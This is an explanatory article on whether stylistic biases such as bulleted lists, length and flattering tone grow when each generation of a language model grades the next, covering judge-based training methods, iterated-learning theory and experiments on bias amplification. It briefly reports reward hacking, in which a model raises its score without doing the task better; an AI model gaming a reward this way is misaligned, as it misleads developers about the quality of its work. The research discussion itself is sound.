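# Whether stylistic biases grow when each generation of a language model grades the next

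## How one model grades the next

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever passage they receive. This first stage, pre-training, gives a model broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering questions. Developers teach it one in a second stage, post-training, which requires some way of telling better answers from worse ones. People can grade the answers, but they are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use existing language models instead. In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) survey this use of language models to score, rank or select, which they call "LLM-as-a-judge".

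A judge is a language model whose scores or choices between answers help to train or evaluate another model. The model that learns from a judge may later grade its own successor. Each full turn of this loop is a generation, which can be a public release or a round of training in an experiment. If the judge rewards a style of writing for its own sake, the next model may adopt that style and later reward it in others. Whether the style also gets stronger with each generation is a separate question that is much harder to answer.

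A stylistic bias is a preference for a feature of form, such as length, layout, vocabulary or tone, beyond what the feature adds to the quality of the answer. A judge is biased if it gives a two-sentence answer an extra point for being formatted as bullet points under a heading, scores a long answer above a short one with the same content, or rewards a warm opening that compliments the question. Rewarding a recipe for numbered steps is not a bias, because they make the recipe easier to follow. Biases can also affect vocabulary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how goblins and gremlins spread through ChatGPT's metaphors after a training reward favoured them. A judge may also score its own answers, or answers like them, above equally good ones, which researchers call self-preference.

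Quality and bias are hard to separate in practice because developers often ask judges to reward good form. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave their judge a five-point scale on which the fourth point depends partly on whether the answer is well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. A judge using that scale is supposed to reward tidy layout, so only the extra credit it gives beyond what the scale calls for is bias.

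### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The new model, still in training, writes four answers. One gives correct advice under headings with a bulleted list, two give the same advice in a plain paragraph, and the last recommends hot water, which can set the stain. An older model scores each answer out of ten, giving the list 9, each paragraph 7, and the hot water answer 5. Training then adjusts the new model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that answers like the first become more likely and answers like the last less likely. Because the list scored higher than paragraphs with the same advice, the new model learns to use headings and bullet points as well as to give correct advice.

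Real set-ups differ from this mainly in scale. In one baseline, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a judge rate each answer from 1 to 10, rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1, and used it directly as the training reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) sampled eight answers to each prompt and trained for 90 steps on the scores of a model-based judge.

### What training does with the grades

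The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses no grades. It trains the model to reproduce example answers piece by piece, and it treats everything in them as correct, including the phrasing and layout.

Reinforcement learning works from rewards instead. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a verdict. Developers then freeze it, as Yuan and colleagues describe, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *RRC* (2026) calls the two main designs discriminative and generative. A discriminative reward model outputs a number directly, while a generative one is a language model that acts as a judge and writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning about the answer.

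Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same training procedure but takes the preferences from a model. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between AI feedback that replaces the human signal and AI feedback that only adds to it. This distinction matters a good deal for drift, because any remaining human ratings anchor the model with information from outside the loop.

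Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model, and a setting controls how far the new model may move from that copy. The pairs can come from people or from a judge. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, averaged three gradings of each, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest, dropping the pair if the two scores tied. In the laundry example, this method would pair the bulleted list with the hot-water answer and leave out the two plain, correct paragraphs.

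Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed, uses the whole group. As *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains, it scores several answers to one prompt and rates each against the others, which removes the need for a second model to estimate how good an answer is in absolute terms. In its standard form the calculation is

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

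For the laundry answers, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the list gets an advantage of +1.41, the hot water −1.41, and the two paragraphs exactly zero. If all four answers had been correct and the judge had scored them 7.2, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.8 based only on form, the advantages would be the same. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, a slight stylistic preference can have as much influence on training as a real difference in quality whenever the answers are otherwise equal.

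GRPO also gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer the same advantage. The heading, the friendly first line and the advice about cold water receive equal credit, and only comparison across many prompts can separate their effects on the score. If headings and good advice usually occur together in high-scoring answers, training has little basis for reinforcing one without the other.

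The training objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, differs from the standard calculation. It subtracts the group average without dividing by the spread, so a small gap in scores stays small. It also penalises the model for moving away from the version that wrote the answers. That version is updated during training, so the penalty limits each step more than the model's total change.

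### Scores, choices and text

An older model can shape a newer one in three ways, each of which passes on style differently: its scores serve as reward, its choices select the training data, or its own text becomes training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same distinctions in its account of automated development, where a model may optimise its successor, filter the data or generate it.

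An older model passes on the most through its text. A new model that trains on the older model's answers picks up habits that no judge rewarded or detected, because those habits are present in the answers. Some developers also train the new model to match the older one's probabilities for each next token, a technique known as distillation, which passes on preferences too slight to show in any single answer.

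A judge can only select from answers that already exist, but its selections can change how common a style is in the training set. If 30 of 100 candidate answers contain bulleted lists, and the judge keeps 20 of those 30 and 30 of the other 70, then 40 per cent of the training set contains lists, up from 30 per cent of the candidates.

When training uses scores, the new model keeps writing answers and the judge keeps grading them, so a preference for lists acts repeatedly on a model that already writes more lists than it did. How far this goes depends partly on whether the judge stays the same. *What Is Missing* (2026) distinguishes a fixed judge, which is a frozen model, from a moving judge, which is the current state of the model in training. It hypothesizes that a moving judge gives less stable feedback, because any change in the model writing the answers also changes the grader.

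### What developers report

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, used older models by all three routes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model of the previous generation, score answers against a reference answer. The same model filtered the questions for an early stage of training, discarding those that were hard to verify and those it could already answer without extended reasoning. Another earlier model, QwQ-32B, wrote the candidate answers for that stage, and human annotators stepped in where it kept failing. A judge's stylistic preferences have less effect when it must compare an answer with a given solution than when it only decides which answer is better. For open-ended questions, where style counts most, Alibaba used a reward model trained on human preference data, and rules checked things like format and instruction-following.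 So the older model's scores probably had less influence on Qwen3's style than its role as grader might suggest. QwQ-32B's answers could influence style more directly, although Alibaba filtered out those with inappropriate shifts of style and deliberately kept that stage small.

Moonshot relied on judges more broadly for Kimi K2.5. Two predecessors, K2 and K2 Thinking, wrote candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning alongside in-house specialist models, and K2 served as the verifier for synthetic visual puzzles. Moonshot used rule-based rewards wherever a solution could be checked. For general tasks, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes generative reward models that grade by the company's own criteria, which deliberately reward matters of form such as an appropriate level of detail and the aesthetic quality of the output. Moonshot also used several alternative sets of grading criteria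 to keep the model from overfitting to any one preference. The passage on rewards does not identify which model these graders were built on, so it is unclear whether K2.5 learned its style from a predecessor's scores or from some other model's.

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using rules that checked accuracy and format. It avoided a neural reward model for fear of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes this reasoning. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used a generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. The model being trained served as its own reward model, learning to judge and to answer at the same time. The writer and the grader shared one set of weights, so the judge in this commercial model changed during training. Rules and test cases still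 covered the easily checked tasks, and a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" supported the rest. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialist models into the final one. It calls the scoring highly robust, but its description of the method includes no test of whether the judge favours the model's own style.

The three companies describe their rewards without saying how much of the training signal came from model judges and how much from rules or people. DeepSeek does not give the size of its minimal set. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward signal but did not say whether a language model produced it. Outsiders can therefore tell from these documents that models grade models in commercial training, and sometimes which ones, but not how strong the loop is.

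### Surviving, growing and fading

The same habit can appear in two successive models without compounding. Suppose 20 per cent of good human answers to a set of questions contain a bulleted list, and this is also the most useful share. If the first-generation model uses lists in 28 per cent of its answers, the excess is 8 percentage points. The table gives four invented histories for the same questions.

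| Share of answers with a list | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Grows | 28% | 32% | 38% | 47% |
| Fades | 28% | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| Levels off | 28% | 32% | 34% | 35% |

In the top row, each model passes on all of its excess, so the bias persists in every generation but does not grow. In the growing case, the excess is multiplied by 1.5 each generation (8, 12, 18, 27 points). This is amplification, the growth of a trait from one generation to the next. In the fading case, the excess halves each time. In the last row, each generation loses half of the excess it inherits and the judge adds another 8 points, so the share rises towards 36 per cent and levels off there. Dampening covers both of these outcomes, whether the excess shrinks over generations or settles at a limited level.

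The growing and levelling histories are identical up to the second generation, so neither an experiment that stops after two rounds nor a comparison of two successive releases can distinguish them. Even in the growing history, the bias cannot grow indefinitely, because the share of answers containing a list cannot exceed 100 per cent.

There are three competing views on which of these histories to expect. The first, based on experiments in which people pass stories or languages along a chain, is that the learners' biases come to dominate, so style drifts towards the models' prior, meaning what a learner expects before it has seen any data. The second is that repeated selection pushes each generation further towards whatever the judge scores highest. The third is that whether inherited traits persist or fade depends on how they are passed down. On this view, they last longer when each model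 starts from its predecessor's weights (carry-over) than when each starts from the same original model (restart) and only data or scores pass between them.

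## The argument from transmission chains that learners' biases win

The idea that learners' biases win comes from research on human memory. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which one participant read a passage and later wrote it down from memory. A second participant did the same with that version, and so on. This procedure, called serial reproduction, was the original transmission chain, a sequence in which each learner learns from what the previous one produced.

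Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, review what happened to Bartlett's passages, which ranged from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. The passages shrank until little more than the gist remained, and participants altered what was left to fit what they already knew. The folk tales contained supernatural events that made no sense to English readers, who left them out or replaced them with something more familiar. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory around existing knowledge and seldom copy it exactly. Later chains have largely supported this, including some in which the material drifted towards gender stereotypes. However, in one set of chains that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, ideas that broke a few everyday expectations survived better than ordinary ones.

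*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, which compares loops of AI systems with Bartlett's chains, notes that his participants also redrew pictures from memory, with a similar drift. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a modern version by Tamariz and Kirby, in which some participants copied an abstract drawing while they could still see it and others drew it from memory. The drawings made from memory became steadily simpler along the chain, as measured by how far a computer could compress the image files. Those made with the original in view also changed, but they stayed as complex as the first one. Copying errors alone did not simplify the drawings, which became simpler only when participants had to fill gaps for themselves.

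Bartlett had no independent measure of what the participants expected, so people could call the drift a move towards the familiar only after seeing the results. To predict where a chain will end, researchers must state the learners' expectations precisely before it starts.

### Why a chain settles at the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, supplied that statement by replacing people with idealised learners. Each learner sees some data, *d*, and infers which hypothesis, *h*, produced it. In their paper the hypotheses are languages, but they can equally be styles of answering a question. The learner begins with a prior, P(h), which gives each hypothesis a probability, and updates it using Bayes' rule:

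P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)

P(d | h) is the probability that a teacher using hypothesis *h* would produce those data. P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The resulting posterior, P(h | d), is the learner's revised probability for each hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. It covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to reach than another, including memory limits and experience from other domains. For a language model, this would include habits from pre-training.

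The learner then adopts one hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish first consider learners who sample from the posterior. Such a learner adopts a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.9 nine times out of ten, and otherwise adopts an alternative. The probability of moving from hypothesis *i* to hypothesis *j* in one generation is

P(i → j) = Σ P(j | d) × P(d | i),

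where the sum runs over all the data the teacher could produce. This transition probability depends only on the current learner's hypothesis, so the sequence of hypotheses is what mathematicians call a Markov chain. Many such chains have a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that another generation leaves unchanged.

For learners who sample, the stationary distribution is the prior. Imagine a very large number of parallel chains whose current learners hold each hypothesis in exactly the proportions of the prior. Between them they produce each possible set of data with probability P(d), which is exactly what the next learners expect. The probability that a next learner adopts *j* is therefore

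Σ P(j | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | j) × P(j) = P(j).

The first step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by P(d). The second step holds because the probabilities of all the data that *j* could produce add up to 1. The proportions therefore stay the same.

A chain moves towards these proportions from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. If two styles never produced the same text and learners never made a mistake, whichever style came first would last for ever. When learners can move between all the hypotheses, the first learner's data loses influence because it enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. The theorem also assumes that each learner sees only the previous learner's output, so it does not cover chains that keep receiving outside evidence.

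### A worked example

Suppose that style A uses bulleted lists and style B uses plain paragraphs. Every learner has a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and sees a single answer, which matches the teacher's style with probability 0.8. A learner who sees a list gives A a posterior of

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

A learner who sees a paragraph gives A a posterior of 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.37. If the teacher uses B, the learner sees a list with probability 0.2 and a paragraph with probability 0.8, and so adopts A with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.48. If the teacher uses A, the learner adopts A with probability of about 0.80.

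A chain started at B is therefore at A with probability 0.48 at the first learner, 0.63 at the second and 0.68 at the third, and the probability settles at 0.70. For a chain started at A, the probability falls to 0.80, 0.73 and then 0.71 before settling at the same level. At that level, switches in the two directions cancel out. Of 1,000 chains, about 143 of the 700 at A switch to B in each generation, and about 143 of the 300 at B switch to A.

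So when learners sample, a style moves toward the frequency set by the prior, and it grows only if it starts below that frequency. If the first model already writes lists as often as its prior favors, repeated learning doesn't make them more common. If it starts from human text with fewer lists, their share rises and then levels off. Neither case produces the runaway growth that people usually fear from compounding bias.

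A chain approaches the prior faster when each generation learns less from the last. If each learner saw one answer, which matched the teacher's style with probability 0.6, a chain started at B would reach A with probability 0.68 at the first learner, because such weak evidence barely changes the prior. If each learner instead saw ten answers, each matching with probability 0.8, the chance of A would be only about 0.04 at the first learner and 0.11 at the third, and it would take 13 learners to get halfway to 0.70. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005), which first proved the theorem, reports the same effect in simulated chains that chose among 260 small languages. With ten observations per generation, some languages dominated for hundreds of generations, although the long-run proportions still matched the prior.

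This slowness matters for language models because developers train them on far more than ten examples. A feature that the examples show clearly and often could remain far from the prior through every release a company makes. The theorem gives more reason to expect quick drift in features that the examples leave open, such as how to lay out an answer to an unfamiliar kind of question.

### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

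The match with the prior depends on learners sampling their hypotheses from the posterior. Suppose instead that they calculate the same posterior but always adopt the most probable hypothesis. With a match probability of 0.8, a learner who sees a list gives A a probability of 0.90 and adopts it, while one who sees a paragraph gives A a probability of 0.37 and adopts B. Each learner therefore follows the one answer it saw. Mistakes in the two directions are equally common, so the probability that a learner adopts A settles at 0.50, and the prior preference for A has no effect.

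With a match probability of 0.6, a B paragraph is weaker evidence for B, and the posterior for A after seeing one is still 0.61, so the learner adopts A whatever it sees. Every generation from the first learner onwards therefore uses A, even though the initial preference for it was mild. The table gives the long-run probability of A for both kinds of learner.

| Chance that an answer matches the teacher's style | Learners who sample | Learners who pick the likeliest |
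|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

For learners who pick the most likely style, the strength of the prior matters only in whether it exceeds a threshold. At a match probability of 0.8, the long-run probability of A is 0.50 for any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.8, and 1.00 for any prior above 0.8. Overlap between the styles also changes the outcome. If half the questions called for one-word answers, in which lists and paragraphs look the same, a learner who saw such an answer would fall back on the prior and adopt A. With a prior of 0.7 and a match probability of 0.8, the long-run probability of A would then be about 0.86.

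Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths demonstrated this kind of exaggeration in 2007, using the regularity of language. In Kirby's summary, some bias towards regular languages had to exist, but its strength made no difference to the languages that emerged. Those languages were more regular when the bottleneck was narrower, meaning that each learner saw fewer examples.

*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, models languages with four meanings, each of which takes one of four forms. Only four of the 256 possible languages are completely regular, with the same form for every meaning. The learners' prior made a completely regular language about 1.7 times as likely as a completely irregular one, and gave the four regular languages a combined probability of about 2 per cent. After many generations, the regular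 languages' combined share was 58 per cent when each learner saw ten examples and 84 per cent when each saw three.

It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights in training, can count as a way of picking the most likely hypothesis. On that reading, a slight stylistic preference could grow far beyond its original strength. But their result for text produced by samplers also holds for learners who average over all the hypotheses instead of picking one, and a language model that has learned to write lists in 30 per cent of its answers seems closer to averaging. Whether a mild preference stays mild depends on which reading is right, and we can't determine that from the mathematics alone.

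### Chains of human learners

In 2007 Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theory on people, using a task for which earlier experiments had measured the bias. When people learn how one quantity depends on another, they tend to expect an upward-sloping straight line. The researchers therefore had a prediction to test, which Bartlett had lacked.

The researchers arranged 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted the height of a vertical one to match a hidden rule. During 50 training trials, the correct height appeared after each response. The student then completed 50 test trials without feedback, half of them with bar widths that had not appeared in training. These test responses became the next student's training material, though the students did not know that their responses would be passed on. The chains were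 divided into four groups of eight. The first student in each chain learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random scatter, depending on the group.

In 28 of the 32 chains, the responses converged on a rising line, usually within a few generations. They stayed on it if the chain had started there, and moved to it if the chain had started with a falling line, a curve or a random scatter. Three other chains ended on a falling line. Two of these had started with a falling line, and the third had started with the random scatter. The last chain had not settled by the ninth student.

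This is good evidence that repeated learning can erase what the first learner saw and replace it with what people expect. It does not show whether the outcome matches the strength of people's prior or only its direction. If their prior for a rising line were about 0.9, 28 chains out of 32 would be close to what sampling predicts, but if it were 0.6, the chains would have exaggerated it. The earlier experiments had shown which functions people favour, but had not measured those preferences precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

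### Learning from several teachers

Every chain so far has had one teacher per learner. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, showed that without this assumption the population may not match the learners' prior, even when learners sample. Smith simulated an infinitely large population with two languages. Each learner had a prior of 0.6 for the first language and saw three utterances, each with a 5 per cent chance of error. When all three utterances came from one randomly chosen teacher, the first language's share settled at 60 per cent, as the theorem predicts. When each utterance could come from a different teacher, and both languages were equally common at the start, its share rose to 98 per cent.

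The strength of the prior hardly affected this outcome. With a prior of 0.51, only a slight preference, the first language still reached 98 per cent. The starting proportions mattered more. If fewer than about 45 per cent of the population initially spoke the first language, the second took over, even though every learner's prior favoured the first.

This happens because learners must choose one language, so even a small majority in the evidence strongly affects their choice. Suppose two of the three utterances belong to the second language and one to the first. With a 5 per cent error rate, those utterances are 19 times more likely to come from a speaker of the second language than from a speaker of the first. The learner adopts the second language with probability 0.93, despite a prior of 0.6 for the first. Whichever language is more common therefore spreads further in each generation.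 More data per learner strengthens this effect, which is the opposite of what happens in a single chain of learners who pick the most likely hypothesis.

In a larger version with 27 languages, Smith found that some languages with a high prior even ended up rarer than those with the lowest. Another complication is that learners can have different priors. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (2021) cites work by Navarro and colleagues in which chains of mixed learners came to express the stronger biases among them.

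Commercial models can also have several teachers, as Kimi K2.5 did. Smith's result suggests that a style most of the teachers share could take over whether or not the new model was inclined towards it, and that an early lead could decide which style wins. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because Smith's learners assume that all their data comes from a single language. Smith acknowledges that learners who understood that their data came from different speakers might restore the original match. A language model can also reproduce a mixture of styles rather than adopt one for all its answers.

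### From people to language models

In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the argument to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They divide each generation into three phases. In the imitation phase, a model learns from its predecessor's examples. The interaction phase then rules out hypotheses that fail some task, for example by filtering or re-ranking the model's outputs. In the transmission phase, the model adopts the most likely remaining hypothesis and writes examples for its successor. Each generation restarts from the same prior.

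Ren and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that, after many generations, the learners' posterior converges on a single hypothesis with a probability of 1. That hypothesis is a peak of the prior, possibly only a local maximum, among the hypotheses that pass the filter. Without a filter, the chain should end at whatever the model initially favoured most. Ren and colleagues note that this can help or harm. Repeated learning makes the model reliable if the prior slightly favours a good rule over a bad one, but if the prior slightly favours one good style over another, the second style disappears and the model's writing becomes less varied.

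Under the proposition, learners who pick the most likely hypothesis converge completely, which is a stronger claim than Griffiths and Kalish made about such learners. They expected the long-run distribution to centre roughly on the peak of the prior, with some spread around it. In the worked example, such learners keep switching between A and B indefinitely when they see one answer with a match probability of 0.8. Complete convergence must therefore depend on a further condition, such as evidence too weak to overturn the prior.

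#### Rule induction

Ren and colleagues tested the theory with a puzzle about a light. Some objects turn the light on, others do not, and the rest are undetermined. A language model saw a few combinations of objects with their results, proposed a rule covering every object, and then generated new combinations that followed the rule, which went into the next generation's prompt. The model's weights never changed, so each generation learned only from the examples in its prompt. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, all since superseded.

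With five objects there were 243 possible rules. Over the generations, the models concentrated almost all their probability on very few of them, and did so faster at lower temperatures, which make a model's choices less random. To control which rules the models favoured, the researchers planted a bias. They named one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment, which made rules with the screen off seem more natural. They tried six strengths of this hint. In five of the six cases, the probability of "screen off" rose to nearly 1 when the examples gave weak evidence. The bias took hold less readily when the evidence was strong. This agrees with the idealised chains, in which the prior has most influence where the data are least informative.

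In another experiment, they added filters. In one version the model checked its own proposed rule against the eight starting examples, and in another an external program did the checking. Two rules that differed only in whether the screen was on or off both fit the examples, so no check against them could favour one rule over the other. The table gives the average number of starting examples that the final rule predicted correctly, followed by the percentage of final rules with the screen off.

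| Model | No filter | Model checks itself | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8 of 8; 70% | 7.0 of 8; 40% | 7.7 of 8; 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6 of 8; 80% | 6.6 of 8; 95% | 7.4 of 8; 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8; 90% | 7.0 of 8; 60% | 7.5 of 8; 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 of 8; 20% | not reported | 6.5 of 8; 30% |

Without a filter, the chains lost accuracy even on the examples they had started from. The external check recovered most of the lost accuracy for every model except Mixtral, but it did not reduce the bias towards "screen off". Ren and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted the bias to grow in this experiment, but the same result is less welcome for stylistic bias. A filter that tests only for correctness will accept a correct answer in either of two styles, so the choice between them depends on the prior.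 The exact percentages should be read with some caution, since the experiment covered only ten target rules and Mixtral ended with the screen off in a minority of cases under both conditions.

#### Word choice and length

Another experiment tested a preference closer to style. A model invented acronyms, along with the words they stood for, and each generation learned from the acronyms of the last. Ren and colleagues called an acronym easy if it was itself a common English word, and expected the model to favour these. In one set of runs, only 4 of the 20 starting examples were easy, but about 94 per cent were easy by the end. When a filter let through only hard acronyms, the share of easy ones reached just 25 per cent, so a filter aimed directly at the preference could hold it back.

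In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B with repeated rounds of DPO, using another language model to rank its answers for helpfulness. Its answers grew steadily longer on average, and ended up much longer than those of either the starting model or a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers stayed helpful. A stronger instruction to be brief made them considerably less helpful.

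Ren and colleagues present this as confirmation that repeated learning amplifies a prior bias, but the experiment does not separate the learner's bias from the judge's. A judge that favors long answers would lengthen them even if the model had no such bias, and the effect of changing the judge's instructions suggests that the judge's preferences mattered a good deal. The training also departs from the theory because each round continued from the previous round's weights (carry-over), whereas the proposition requires every generation to start with the same prior.

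#### Examples and evaluations

The theory also assumes that generations pass examples to one another. Ren and colleagues concede that self-rewarding methods, in which a model evaluates its own answers or another model's, do not directly fit this assumption. They suggest that the framework may still offer some insight if the evaluation counts as part of the data.

That suggestion doesn't resolve the main difficulty. Bayes' rule describes what a learner should infer from an example of its teacher's writing, but a score shows only how highly the judge rated text that another model may have written. A judge that writes plain paragraphs could still give higher scores to lists. The prior in the theorem describes what learners expect to see, but when a chain passes on choices instead of examples, the preferences of whoever makes those choices can move the chain away from that prior.

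## The argument from repeated selection that the judge's taste is maximised

A judge that only grades produces no text for the next model to copy. The new model writes the candidate answers, and the judge's scores determine how much each one counts in training. A plant breeder similarly chooses which plants reproduce without contributing any seed.

Under repeated selection, drift comes from the judge's preferences among the available answers, and it stops only when those answers all get the same score. Unlike retelling, selection leaves no gaps for learners to fill with their own expectations.

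### Chains of choices

Psychologists have built chains of this kind with people. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, showed each participant two objects and asked which one belonged to a certain category, so no one had to reproduce anything from memory. The next trial paired the chosen object with a randomly altered version of itself.

Suppose that p(x) is the probability a person gives to object *x* within the category. The method assumes that the person picks a new object *x′* over the current object *x* with probability

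p(x′) ÷ (p(x′) + p(x)).

This is the Luce choice rule. The method also requires symmetric proposals: it must be as likely to offer *x′* when the current object is *x* as to offer *x* when the current object is *x′*. Under these conditions, the chain eventually visits each object in proportion to p(x). Once it does so, moves from *x* to *x′* happen at a rate proportional to p(x) × p(x′) ÷ (p(x) + p(x′)). Swapping the two objects leaves that expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent and cancel out.

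Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on drawings of fish. They taught people to recognise fish from a farm, whose heights clustered around an average, and then ran three chains per person from different starting heights. The average height in the chains closely matched the average people had learned, although the heights were somewhat more spread out. They excluded ten of the 50 participants from the analysis, eight of them because their three chains never crossed, so the result describes people whose chains appeared to settle.

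Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, put GPT-4 in the participant's place and had it choose which of two colours better matched an object. They also asked it to name the colour directly. For a lemon, the most typical colour from its choices lay 3.2 units from the one people gave, while the colour it named lay 13.5 units away. This is one task with an old model, but it shows that a model's choices can reveal different preferences from its own output, so a judge may not reward the style it writes in.

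People often choose more consistently than the Luce rule predicts. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for this by raising each probability to a power γ, and the chain then settles at frequencies proportional to p(x)^γ. If a judge gives lists a probability of 0.7 and paragraphs 0.3, lists make up 70 per cent of its chain of choices when γ is 1 and 84 per cent when γ is 2.

The chain goes no further because the proposals come from outside it. Even after lists have won many times, the next trial still includes a paragraph. Model training lacks this safeguard because the next candidates are made from the previous winners.

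### Picking one answer out of several

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when models are trained on the preferred outputs of earlier models. Its motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick a favourite, and the favourites end up in datasets used to train later models. The mathematics requires only a score for each candidate, so it applies equally to a judge that picks training answers for a language model.

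In each round, the current model writes *K* answers to a prompt. The judge gives answer *x* a score r(x) and picks one answer, choosing *x* with probability

e^r(x) ÷ (sum of e^r over all K answers).

This is the Luce rule again, extended to more than two options. The score corresponds to the logarithm of the probability in the fish experiment. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) shows that people who judge by that logarithm, with some random noise, would choose this way.

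The next model then trains on the picks. If it learns to reproduce them exactly, the new probability of an answer is its old probability times a multiplier:

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × average of [K × e^r(x) ÷ (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals)].

The average is over the rivals the model might have written. *K* is in the numerator because *x* could have been any of the candidates. The multiplier is above 1 for answers that tend to beat their rivals, but it cannot exceed *K*, so a small set of candidates limits how far one round can move the model.

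When *K* is very large, the rivals' average hardly varies from one draw to the next, and the update simplifies to

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × e^r(x) ÷ (average of e^r under the current model).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a list against a paragraph by the same factor. The judge in the example gives lists 0.7 and paragraphs 0.3, so the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The table compares a chain of choices with two kinds of training. All three use this judge and start with lists in half of all answers.

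| Share of lists | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of choices, outside proposals | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Training on picks from 2 answers | 50% | 60% | 70% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| Training on picks from very many answers | 50% | 70% | 84% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The judge's taste is the same in all three rows. Only the source and number of candidates differ, which is enough to turn a moderate preference into near-uniformity.

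#### Many rounds and one weak penalty

After *t* rounds of the large-*K* update, the probability of an answer is proportional to p(0)(x) × e^(t × r(x)), where p(0) is the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a formula of the same form. That method usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to p(0)(x) × e^(r(x) ÷ β).

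The two formulas agree when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of selection have the same effect as one reinforcement learning run with a penalty a tenth as strong as the one that matches a single round. This extends the argument from judges that select training data to judges whose scores serve directly as reward. A penalty on distance from the latest model would therefore let a preference build up over the generations, while a penalty on distance from the original model would limit the total build-up.

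#### Where the process stops

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1) ÷ K) × (variance of e^r) ÷ (highest possible e^r).

As selection removes low-scoring answers, the variance, which is the spread of scores among the model's own answers, falls towards zero. The gains shrink with it, as in the last row of the table. In the long run, only answers with the highest score remain, provided that the starting model had some chance of writing them. If several styles tie for the highest score, they keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the starting model.

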